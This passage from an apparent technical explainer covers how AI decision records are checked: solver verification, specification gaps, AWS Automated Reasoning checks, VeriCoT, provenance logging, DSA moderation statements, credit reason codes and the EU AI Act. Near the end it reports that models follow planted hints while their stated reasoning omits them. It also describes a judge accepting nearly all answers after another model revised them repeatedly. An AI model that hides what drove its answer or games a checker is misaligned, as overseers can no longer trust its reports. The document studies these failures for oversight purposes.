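A program can check a good deal of a record without knowing anything about refunds or medicine. The order runs roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. The record parses, and each entry has the fields it needs.
2. Every pointer leads to an earlier entry.
3. No step depends on itself, directly or through other steps.
4. Each conclusion follows from the premises and rule that the step cites.
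5. The last conclusion is the answer that the model gave.

The third check matters only for formats that allow entries in any order, because no loop can form when every entry points only to earlier ones. Suppose an airline's saver fares are its only non-refundable fares. One step concludes that a ticket is non-refundable because it is a saver fare, and another concludes that it is a saver fare because it is non-refundable. Each step is valid by itself, but together they don't show that the ticket is either a saver fare or non-refundable.

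The fifth check catches cases where the reasons in the record support refusing the refund but the message grants it. This check takes so little compute that it can run before the fourth.

### The solver test

The fourth check needs a solver. Z3, a common choice, searches for values that make a set of formulas true together, and it can handle arithmetic as well as true-or-false statements. The program gives the solver the premises, the rule and the *negation* of the conclusion. If no values make them all true, the conclusion can't be false when the premises and the rule are true, so the step is valid. If the solver finds values that do, those values are a counterexample. Solvers sometimes run out of time, which leaves the step unchecked.

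The flawed refund record has one step, which concludes "full refund" from the cancellation time (F2) and the 24-hour rule (R1). Here is that step in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, with R1 translated without its exception:

```
(declare-const cancelled_within_24h Bool)
(declare-const departs_within_7_days Bool)
(declare-const full_refund Bool)

(assert cancelled_within_24h)                      ; F2
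(assert (=> cancelled_within_24h full_refund))     ; R1
(assert (not full_refund))                         ; negated conclusion
(check-sat)                                        ; result: unsat
```

The first two assertions force `full_refund` to be true, and the third forces it to be false. No assignment satisfies all the assertions, so the step passes.

Now put the exception into R1 and leave the rest alone:

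```
(assert (=> (and cancelled_within_24h
                 (not departs_within_7_days))
            full_refund))                          ; R1 with its exception
(check-sat)                                        ; result: sat
```

This time the solver finds an assignment in which the passenger cancelled within 24 hours, the flight departs within 7 days, and no full refund is due. The step fails because the record contains no departure date to rule out this case. The counterexample happens to describe the passenger's actual ticket.

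The solver made no mistake in either run. The verdict changed because the formalisation of R1 changed, and the first formalisation reflected only clause 1. A solver's verdict is reliable only if the formulas it receives are accurate.

A further run checks the premises alone for contradictions, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Another tests whether the opposite conclusion follows. With the exception in place, neither "full refund" nor "no full refund" follows from F2 and R1, so a clerk knows to look for a missing fact.

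The program should assert only the entries that the step cites. If it asserts everything established so far, a step with the wrong citations can still pass, and the airline will get the wrong list of affected conclusions when it withdraws a fact. Surplus citations are harder to catch, because adding an irrelevant premise doesn't make a valid step invalid.

### Errors in the formalisation

Program verification has long had this problem. A specification states formally what a program must do, and a verifier checks the program against it. *SpecRL* (2026) gives the example of a program, Max, that returns the largest number in a list. The specification requires a result at least as large as every number in the list, so it would accept 1,000 as the maximum of 3, 5 and 8. It also excludes empty lists, which the program can handle. The program still passes because the verifier checks only whether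 it meets the specification, not whether the specification rules out wrong results.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a capable model writes a good specification. It used 500 real software issues, each describing a problem in ordinary English. Given each issue and the code, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a formal specification of the correct behaviour and an implementation that a verifier would accept. Three language-model auditors then tried to break each specification, running trial implementations through the verifier.

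A specification was *sound* if correct code could satisfy it and *complete* if no buggy version of the functions it described could satisfy it. It also had to describe enough functions to cover everything the issue required. The paper calls this last property faithfulness, but here the term refers to how well a specification matches an issue, not to what caused a model's answer.

Averaged over three verification tools, about 56% of the specifications passed the whole audit. 3.9% failed on completeness and 13.1% on soundness, but 42.5% failed because they did not cover the intended behaviour. A specification could therefore be sound and complete for the functions it described and still be rejected, because the fix also needed changes to functions that the specification left unconstrained. The equivalent for an airline would be correct formulas for clauses 1 and 2 but none for clause 9 on group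 bookings, so a solver would always approve steps that ignore clause 9.

These omissions made the model's specifications less useful in practice. When it wrote its own specification and verified its code against it, it resolved between 83.8% and 85.6% of the issues, compared with 85.0% without one. Given a correct specification, it resolved 95.1% on average. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the model still resolved 6.9 percentage points more issues with the specification than with that information alone.

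There may not be a single correct formalisation, either. Ma and colleagues produced four specifications of a one-line fix to Django, a web framework, so that deleting an object also clears its identifier in memory. They used three formal languages and structured English. All four specifications exclude the original bug, but code that satisfies one won't necessarily satisfy another. For example, one formal version requires exactly one deletion command, while the English version requires that the fix work when a developer has renamed the identifier field. The wording of a refund policy often leaves choices like these open, so the policy's owners have to make them.

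Formal specifications worked better than careful English ones. When the model received correct specifications in structured English, 97.8% of its patches passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0% also passed an audit that searched for inputs on which they behaved differently from the correct patch. That is a drop of 17.8 points, compared with 0.9 points for formal specifications. The model could run a verifier on the formal versions while it worked but had no such tool for the English ones, so the gap probably reflects that feedback as much as the notation.

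The 42.5% is not an error rate for policies, because software repositories are harder to describe than refund policies and the auditors were themselves language models. But the typical error, leaving out something relevant, also occurs in policies, as the flawed refund record shows.

### Amazon's system for policy questions

Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the best-documented system for checking answers against ordinary company policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. "Neurosymbolic" means that language models do the translating and formal logic does the checking.

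The system translates the policy once, in advance. It splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each into typed variables and if-then rules. If the output has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again. The system then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines the rules. Staff who know the policy can read the rules in English generated from templates, correct them, and run test questions. A separate tool checks for unused variables and contradictory rules.

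Each time the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions that use the policy's variables. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor's funds are at least 50 and the conclusion that entry is allowed. A solver then compares the three translations by meaning, so different wordings of the same formula count as agreement. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the system returns two of the translations with a case in which they differ.

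Once the translations agree, the solver can reach four verdicts:

- *Valid*: the conclusion follows from the policy and the premises.
- *Invalid*: the conclusion contradicts them.
- *Satisfiable*: the conclusion could be true or false.
- *Impossible*: the premises contradict the policy.

An and colleagues illustrate "Satisfiable" with a park's admission prices. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. The ordinary senior price, with a processing fee and tax, is $35.75. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using credits reduces her discount, but if she buys $15 of credit for $9, her total falls to about $35.34, which she can afford. The solver found this case. An and colleagues also asked two Claude models to judge the chatbot's answer, and both accepted it.

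For their main test, An and colleagues took questions about written policies, along with human-annotated answers, and altered some of the answers, for instance by removing a necessary condition. They ran each of the 563 examples three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. No human had reviewed the formal policies. They used the same examples to test language-model judges, which read the policy and the answer and give a verdict without a solver.

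| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Faulty answers approved (of 558) | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 94.4% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 92.2% |
| Language-model judge, three verdicts must agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 92.4% |
| One language-model judge with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 92.7% |
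| FACTS Grounding, one verdict per response | 991 (87.6%) | 274 (49.1%) | 78.3% |

An and colleagues report 99.4% *soundness* for the strict version of ARc. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful approvals, and the strict version made 10 wrongful approvals in 1,689 decisions. A system that never approved anything would score 100%, so they also report the share of correct answers that were approved, which was only 14.9%. The strict version approved 179 answers in total, or 10.6% of the cases.

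The last column shows that about one in 18 of ARc's approvals was wrong, against one in 14 for the single judge, but 179 approvals are too few to establish a difference that small. Most of ARc's advantage in soundness came from approving fewer answers. Repeated translation also reduced approvals, cutting the wrongful ones from 27 to 10 and nearly halving the correct ones. Agreement among three translations of an answer can't reveal an error in the policy's formulas, because all three use the same policy.

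Whether the low approval rate is acceptable depends on what happens to the other answers. If they go to clerks, the airline pays for more staff but makes few wrong promises. ARc also returns either a counterexample or the rules behind its verdict, which a clerk can inspect more easily than a judge's opinion.

Human review of the policy seems to help more than repeated translation. An and colleagues formalised Ryanair's refund policy, which begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Exceptions appear later, including one for passengers denied boarding. The automatic translation kept the first rule absolute and added the exception as a separate rule. When a test answer correctly stated that a passenger denied boarding was eligible for a refund, the system returned "Impossible" and listed the two conflicting rules.

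Reviewers spent several hours fixing faults of this kind. They also had to settle questions that the policy leaves open, such as whether a passenger who did travel can claim for a five-hour delay. On 62 test questions, the number of correct answers approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrongful approvals fell from two to none. These results are encouraging, but the test is small, and the reviewers had already run about two-thirds of the questions while making their corrections.

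AWS sells the system as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for applications that use language models. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. When the system became generally available in August 2025, AWS offered "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Its technical documentation is more careful. According to *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the solver's part is mathematically sound but the translation may contain errors, and customers who trust their rules should check the translation first when a test fails. The accuracy of the translation depends heavily on how customers describe each variable. For example, if a description doesn't mention that the unit is months, "2 years" of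 service may not be converted to 24.

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* adds that the product works only in US English and reports its findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software must decide whether to send, rewrite or withhold an answer. Source documents are limited to 50,000 characters. Customers have to split longer ones and merge the results, and splitting could easily separate a rule from its exceptions. An and colleagues list adopters in education, finance and logistics, but their performance figures come from benchmarks and test questions, not live use.

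### Checking free-text reasoning

ARc checks an answer against a policy. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies the solver to each step of a model's free-text reasoning. A language model translates each sentence in turn into logic, and Z3 tests whether it follows from what the system has already established, contradicts it, or does neither. If it does neither, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. If the sentence follows once the premise is added, the system accepts both and moves to the next sentence.

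In one example, the reasoning is that Charlie was born in 2005 and so is at most 18 in 2023. The second claim doesn't follow from the first by logic alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. With that premise, the step passes. It would have failed if the conclusion had been that Charlie was at most 15.

The reasoning came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A chain passed only if every step did.

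| Test set | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial logic problems) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

A pass is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic problems but much weaker evidence on the biomedical questions, where it raises accuracy by less than three points. These figures cover only final answers, so they don't measure how many accepted chains had sound reasoning.

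Without the search for missing premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 0.6% and 2.9%. Prose reasoning leaves so much unsaid that a strict checker rejects nearly all of it. But a program that adds missing premises can also add a false one and make a flawed argument pass. To repair the flawed refund record, it could add "the flight departs at least 7 days after purchase". The full refund would then follow, and nothing in the record contradicts the added premise, so only a comparison with the booking would show that it is false.

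Feng and colleagues therefore have a second language model assess the premises. It rated 87.3% to 96.4% of the premises attributed to a source as supported, and 83.9% to 93.0% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. On the tax questions, it did not rate about one in six common-sense premises as acceptable.

The system can also return its findings to the first model and prompt it to revise its reasoning. Revision made the reasoning easier to verify but hardly improved the answers. On the logic problems, the pass rate rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two sets, pass rates rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

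### Reasoning outside the record

With Chen and colleagues' format, every formal step can pass even if the prose relied on an assumption that the model left out of the record. The same gap can arise when a system translates the prose itself but can't express a sentence in logic. VeriCoT marks such a step as untranslatable and fails the whole chain, which partly explains its low pass rates. AWS's product can still return "Valid" for the parts it translated, and lists the rest separately. Its documentation gives the example of a student who claims he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the claim may come back as valid, with "fake doctor's note" listed as untranslated. Customers' software should treat any untranslated text as a reason to withhold automatic approval.

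The gap disappears if the model writes no prose. In *SCOPE*, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a small model to prove statements in elementary mathematics by choosing operations from a list of 194. A separate program does the arithmetic, and another writes the proof in Lean, which checks every inference. The system proved 191 of 218 test statements. This works because somebody could list all the useful operations in advance. An airline could more realistically use a template to generate the passenger's letter from the checked entries, so that the letter at least contains no unchecked claims. The model's earlier prose may still have influenced which entries it wrote.

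### Decisions without a formal rule

Some policies allow a refund "in exceptional circumstances" without defining the phrase, so a formula cannot determine whether a cancelled wedding qualifies. AWS advises that automated reasoning is unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment.

The checks still apply to the rest of the record. The judgment "the circumstances are exceptional" can have its own entry, with the name of whoever made it. The solver can then confirm that the refund follows if that entry is accepted, but a person or a second model has to assess the entry.

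The error rates of such judges depend heavily on how strict they are. In An and colleagues' test, a judge that needed three matching verdicts approved 5.4% of the faulty answers but failed to approve two-thirds of the correct ones. When FACTS Grounding, which also uses a language model as judge, assessed each response as a whole, it failed to approve only an eighth of the correct answers but approved nearly half of the faulty ones. All these questions had definite answers, so the rates provide little evidence about exceptional circumstances, where reasonable people disagree and researchers can measure only how often a judge agrees with those people.

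A judge becomes less reliable when another model revises its answers until the judge accepts them. An and colleagues tried this with a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge, which accepted 42.0% of the answers at first and 99.8% after up to ten revisions. Human annotators had found that 14 of the questions could not be answered from the source, but the judge eventually accepted answers to all 14. A judge that required three matching verdicts accepted answers to nine of them, and ARc accepted an answer to one.

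It is safer to ask the second model for something a program can test. When Ma and colleagues audited patches that had passed the hidden tests, an auditor's doubt counted only if the auditor wrote a new test that failed on the model's patch and passed on the correct one. Under this rule, the share of issues counted as resolved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. For the flawed refund record, the second model would have to name a clause or fact that overturns the refund. If it names clause 2 and the departure date, a program can look up both and rerun the solver with them. The refund may still be wrong even if the second model finds nothing.

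## Tracing a decision to its sources and keeping the record

A step can be valid and still rest on a false premise. A solver that accepts C1 of the refund record, "departure is 5 days after purchase", has checked the subtraction but not the dates. Somebody has to compare the dates with the booking, possibly two years later, after the airline has changed its booking system, policy and model.

### What to store

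| Item | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The input, including the passenger's message | To see what the passenger asked for and which facts the model received |
| Each retrieved document, with its version | The booking may have changed since the decision |
| The text of the rules in force that day | The airline may since have changed the 7-day limit |
| The versions of the model and prompt | To find other decisions that share a fault |
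| Tool calls and their results | To tell a lookup that returned the wrong date from a model that miscopied the right one |
| Human edits, with names and times | To tell a clerk's correction from the model's draft |
| The record itself and the message sent | Running the model again may not reproduce them |

The last row matters because language models usually choose tokens partly at random and companies retire old models, so a later reader can rarely recreate the model's output. The reader can still recompute the refund from the stored premises and rules, but could not do so from an ordinary log of inputs and outputs.

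The record should also be made at the time of the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) takes this requirement from administrative law. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust any it adds later. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. The refund record works well for explaining and re-deriving the decision, but it doesn't mention that a partial refund may still be due or where the passenger can appeal.

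### Linking a premise to its source

PROV, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a standard vocabulary for describing where things came from. It has three basic types, connected by named relations. *Entities* are things such as a booking, a premise or a letter. *Activities* are events such as a database query or a clerk's edit. *Agents* are the people, organisations or software responsible.

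Here is how the airline's software might describe the origin of F3, the premise that the flight departs on 15 March:

```
used(lookup_7, booking_v1)             the query read version 1 of the booking
wasGeneratedBy(result_7, lookup_7)     the query returned a departure date
used(draft_3, result_7)                the model call received that date
used(draft_3, policy_v4)               ... and version 4 of the policy
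used(draft_3, prompt_v12)              ... and version 12 of the prompt
wasAssociatedWith(draft_3, model_v2)   this version of the model ran
wasGeneratedBy(F3, draft_3)            the model call produced F3
wasDerivedFrom(F3, result_7)           F3 restates the returned date
```

A reader who doubts the refusal starts at C2 and follows its pointers to C1 and then to F3. From F3, the PROV links lead to result_7, the query lookup_7 and version 1 of the booking, where the departure field contains 15 March, so F3 is grounded.

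Suppose the airline later moved the flight to 18 March and its system updated every booking. The current version shows a departure eight days after purchase, so a clerk who looked only at that version would wrongly conclude that clause 2 never applied. The link to version 1 prevents this mistake.

The software that runs the query should write these lines, not the language model, because the software can identify which version it read. Even when correct, the line `used(draft_3, policy_v4)` shows only that the model received the policy, not that the policy influenced its answer.

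Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, combines PROV with a graph of the argument. The graph has six types of node: claims, rules, evidence, assumptions, inferences and uncertainty. In the refund case, C2 is a claim, clause 2 is a rule and the booking entry is evidence. If nobody has checked that both dates are in the same time zone, that is an assumption. A language model drafts the graph from retrieved documents, and a conventional program accepts it only if it passes five checks:

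1. Every claim links to at least one piece of evidence, or carries the label "assumption" and goes to a person for approval.
2. All the evidence comes from authorised sources.
3. The graph contains every subclaim and procedural step that the policy requires for this type of claim.
4. No two claims conflict, unless the graph marks the conflict explicitly.
5. Every node that the model wrote has PROV links to the versions of the model and prompt, the set of retrieved documents and any human edits.

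If a check fails, the program explains the fault, and the model or a person revises the graph.

The third check would catch the flawed refund record if somebody had listed the departure date as a required item. Moghaddam argues that unsupported claims cannot enter the stored record without review, but the first check confirms only that a link to evidence exists. A claim that cites an irrelevant clause would pass. Moghaddam supports the design with an analysis of its rules and with worked examples, but reports no measured results.

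### Empty and false records

Brandes tested which faults a format check can detect, using his own JSON schema for decision records. He deleted required sections, emptied fields and broke links in three invented records, which gave 164 faulty variants. The schema rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were empty. Brandes chose the faults, so these counts don't estimate how often real records fail.

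Stricter checks caught the empty fields and broken links, but no check on the record alone can detect a careful falsification. In one invented case, annotators had disagreed about a label, and Brandes rewrote the record to make the decision look unanimous. The altered record passed every check. Only a comparison with the annotation platform's own log would have revealed the change.

Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners, some of whom described coworkers who falsified records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The airline should therefore keep the booking history and the query log in systems that neither the model nor the refund team can edit.

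A truthful record of a bad decision is much more useful. In another of Brandes's cases, a system took a rule for changes made after a clinical trial had started and applied it to a change made before the trial started. The record included the dates of the change and the trial's start, so a reader who reapplied the rule would find the mistake.

### When a real quotation does not support the claim

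Premises from a database are fairly easy to check, because a program can compare the recorded value with the database field. Premises from prose are harder to check. The usual safeguard is to make the model quote its source and have a program search the source for the quotation, which catches invented quotations but not irrelevant ones.

Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, measured the difference while studying what outsiders can infer about a company from its public documents. He invented 16 companies and wrote 128 questions, such as how many people a company employs or whether it is preparing to raise money. He gave each of four language models a company's whole public record and told them to answer only from it, to reply "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient, and to cite exact quotations.

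Al Ameen counted an answer as quote-backed if every quotation appeared word for word in the document it cited. He then compared the answers with the facts about each company, leaving out answers too ambiguous to score. In a separate audit of the correct quote-backed answers, a judge saw the question, the answer and the cited documents, but not the answer key, and decided whether the citation established the answer.

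| Model | Cited answers with only verbatim quotations | Quote-backed answers that were correct | Correct quote-backed answers that the citation established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 73% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 56% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 50% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92% | 49% | 30% |

Many of the failures came from questions that the documents did not answer. For 56 of the 128 questions, neither the four models nor two versions of Al Ameen's program gave a correct answer for any company. The models often guessed instead of answering "undetermined", and attached a quotation to the guess. One cited a sentence about last year's accounts as evidence that no funding round was in preparation. Such a guess is often right, because most companies are not raising money at any given time, but the quotation does not support it.

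The results improved when the documents contained more answers. When Al Ameen added 64 articles stating 363 facts in plain prose, the share of quote-backed answers that were correct rose to between 62% and 79%. The citation now established 90% of Gemini's correct quote-backed answers and 48% of Llama's. The lower figures therefore show what can happen when a model must answer from sources that may not contain the answer, and are not general error rates for citations. A refund system is in the same position when a booking lacks a field.

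Al Ameen's own program answers questions by extracting facts from the documents and applying fixed rules to them, without using a generative model. Its most strongly supported answers come with a certificate that names the facts and the rule, so that anyone can rerun the step. Of the 45 certified answers that he could score, 42 (93%) were correct, but the program certified only 54 of a possible 2,048 answers.

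A certificate doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. An earlier version of the program read that salary letters were going to "around 400 of the team" and concluded that the company employed 400 people, when it employed 450. Given real documents about Apple, the program produced a certified answer that named Apple as its own main competitor.

A genuine quotation can fail to support a refund premise in several ways:

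- The passage is incomplete. Clause 1 does promise a refund within 24 hours, but clause 2 makes an exception.
- The passage concerns something else, such as another passenger with the same surname.
- The passage is out of date, because the airline has since replaced the clause.
- The passage merely fails to mention something. A message that doesn't mention a group booking is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

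A program can catch the second and third faults if the documents carry booking numbers and dates. For the others, a person or a second model has to check whether the passage supports the premise. Al Ameen proposes asking the question again with only the cited quotation and counting the answers that no longer follow. This test would catch irrelevant quotations, but the quotation of clause 1 would pass because the exception is elsewhere in the policy.

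### Given, inferred or missing

A system can also check premises before it reasons from them. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with three prompts. The first has the model list what it would need to know to answer the question, without answering it. The second has it check whether the question supports each item. The third has it answer using only the supported items, citing them by number.

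The method distinguishes three kinds of premise. For the refund, "the flight departs on 15 March" is *given*, because it is in the booking. "The flight departs five days after purchase" is *inferred*, because it follows from two given dates. "The ticket is not part of a group booking" is *missing* if nothing in the file settles it. The published audit prompt labels both given and inferred premises "supported". An airline would do better to label them separately, because a clerk checks a given premise by looking it up and an inferred one by recalculating it.

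Abdaljalil and colleagues prove that no unsupported premise can affect the answer if the audit makes no mistakes and the answer depends only on the question and the approved premises. However, their third prompt still includes the rejected premises, marked "missing", and only tells the model not to use them. Deleting them would bring the method closer to the proof's conditions, though the model could still reintroduce a rejected premise by itself.

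They also give an upper limit on the harm from an imperfect audit. In words, the additional expected error is at most the sum of two quantities:

- for each unsupported premise, the probability that the audit approves it and the model uses it
- for each supported premise that the answer needs, the probability that the audit rejects it, multiplied by the most harm its loss could do

The second quantity can be large for a policy with exceptions. If the audit wrongly rejects the departure date, the remaining premises are the same as those in the flawed refund record. A missing premise should therefore stop the decision or make it conditional. The third prompt includes an instruction to give a conditional answer when a critical premise is missing.

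The experiments cover three small models and three sets of arithmetic word problems. With Mistral-7B, the method correctly answered 48%, 64% and 74% of the problems in the three sets, 4 to 8 percentage points more than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The gains were smaller with Phi-3.5, which was already better at these problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues measured correct answers and did not count how many unsupported premises the method failed to catch. School arithmetic problems tend to supply every fact the solver needs, so they are a poor test of whether a model detects a missing fact.

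### Compulsory reasons in content moderation

Some institutions already have to give structured reasons for millions of decisions. Their records show what people and companies enter when the law requires a reason. The decisions may come from human moderators, simple filters or statistical models, often without a language model, so the records are evidence about reporting systems, not about how language models justify answers.

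The largest example comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement covers the restriction, the facts, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why that ground applies, and how to seek redress. Online platforms also send a version without personal data to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that earlier transparency reports gave totals for periods of six months or more. The database instead has an entry for each decision, and it held more than 4.7 billion statements when Brandes consulted it.

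Its fields have fixed options for many answers. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), which covers the database's first two months, lists the type of content, the ground, the restriction and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. The options do not always fit, and *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that no field shows that an action targeted an account rather than a piece of content, so platforms have to choose "other" and explain in free text.

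Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared these with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all at X (formerly Twitter).

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, returned to the same eight platforms with 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. Every platform filled in the compulsory fields, but many entries were wrong or uninformative:

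- Several platforms reported moderating posts before anybody had published them. TikTok submitted more than 12,000 such statements for a single day, about 0.1% of its total for that day.
- On average, platforms gave the reason as "scope of platform service" in about 41% of statements. This category covers anything from age limits to nudity, and its use had barely fallen from about 43% in the database's first months.
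- TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used the optional fields.
- X reported that people made 99% of its decisions without automation and with no delay, although it mainly moderated synthetic media. Tessa and colleagues consider this implausible, because such material is hard to detect by hand at that scale.

A program can easily find the impossible dates, but the vague reasons are a bigger problem because they are valid entries. Tessa and colleagues wanted to know whether moderation changed around the 2024 European elections, and for most of the sudden peaks they couldn't tell. The exception was a peak at LinkedIn in September 2024, which they could link to election misinformation because the platform had chosen the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections.

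Free text did not fill the gaps. Brandes read 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms, and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. In one of the better statements, the platform objected that a browser extension requested two named permissions it did not use. Another platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for facts. A third admitted that it copied the date of the decision into the field for the content's date so that the upload would work. These proportions are rough, because a language model did the initial grading, which Brandes then checked, and 23 of the statements came from one day. None of the 25 included a route for appeal, partly because the database was designed without a field for it and users get that information separately.

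An airline can expect both clerks and models to put something in every compulsory field, so it should read a sample of the entries.

### Reason codes for refused credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and a regulation under it require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders commonly use reason codes, short identifiers for standard phrases such as "card balances too high relative to limits".

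With a simple scorecard, software can work out the codes by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with an average. The official commentary on the regulation accepts either the average among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or the average among all applicants. These can give different results, as in this invented case:

| Factor | This applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
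|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 20 | 50 | 45 |

The largest shortfall is in card balances (30 points) when the comparison is with applicants near the pass mark, but in payment history (35 points) when it is with all applicants. Both comparisons describe the same score accurately, but they would give an applicant different advice about what to fix first. In more complex models, factors interact and have no separate points, so the lender needs another method to estimate how much each one contributed.

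A reason code also contains much less information than a justification record. It names a factor but usually omits the applicant's figure, the threshold and the source of the data. If the lender's file has the wrong card balance, the applicant may learn that balances were the problem but not which balance the lender used.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that lenders must give specific reasons for credit decisions even if their model is too complex for them to identify the reasons easily. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau gave general grounds for the withdrawals, including that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

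The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but not the Act or the regulation, so lenders still have to give reasons. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, and WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* describes new limits on special-purpose credit programmes, which are separate from refusal notices. A lender with a complex model therefore still has the same basic duty, but less official guidance on how to meet it.

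### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has rules on both logs and explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not list in detail which events to record.

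Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Neither article of the Act requires a record of premises, rules and steps. A log of times, inputs and outputs could satisfy the first, and a clear letter in ordinary prose could satisfy the second. A justification record would make such a letter easier to write and check.

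The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas that Annex III of the Act lists, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services
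- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only the high-risk systems in Annex III, so in practice it will probably start to matter in December 2027 too. The EU may also change its data protection law, which has separate rules on automated decisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the proposed changes are still under negotiation.

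Annex III lists credit assessment, but not airline refunds, so a bank that uses AI to assess applicants in the EU will need both the logs and the explanations.

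## Testing whether the answer depends on the record

To find out whether the model used the record to reach its answer, researchers change the input or the record and see whether the answer changes as it should. Checking a refund record against the policy and the booking can't show this.

### Earlier tests on free text

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added cues to the input that pushed a model towards a particular answer. For instance, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models often followed the cue and then wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention it. Similarly, a model might grant a refund because the passenger is furious but cite only the 24-hour rule. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models that reason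 at length before answering also frequently used hints they were given without mentioning them.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning instead. They cut it short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and then had the model answer. If the answer stays the same under all these changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

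Planting a cue tests only for the influence of the cue the researcher chose. Inserting a mistake into prose reasoning has no single correct effect on the answer. If the answer stays the same, the researcher can't easily tell whether the model ignored its reasoning, corrected the mistake later, or reached a conclusion that didn't depend on it.

### Edits with one right consequence

A program can use a record to calculate how an edit should affect the answer. For example, an edit to the refund record could remove C2, change the departure date in F3 to 25 March, and change the interval in C1 to 15 days. Clause 2 would then no longer apply, so the record would support a full refund. If the model still refuses one, it has not followed the record.

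Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 12 open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They chose four benchmarks in which a fixed function turns the record into the answer:

- *Chemistry grading* (RiceChem). The record is a checklist of six to eight points that a student's answer should make, each marked True or False. The grade is the number marked True.
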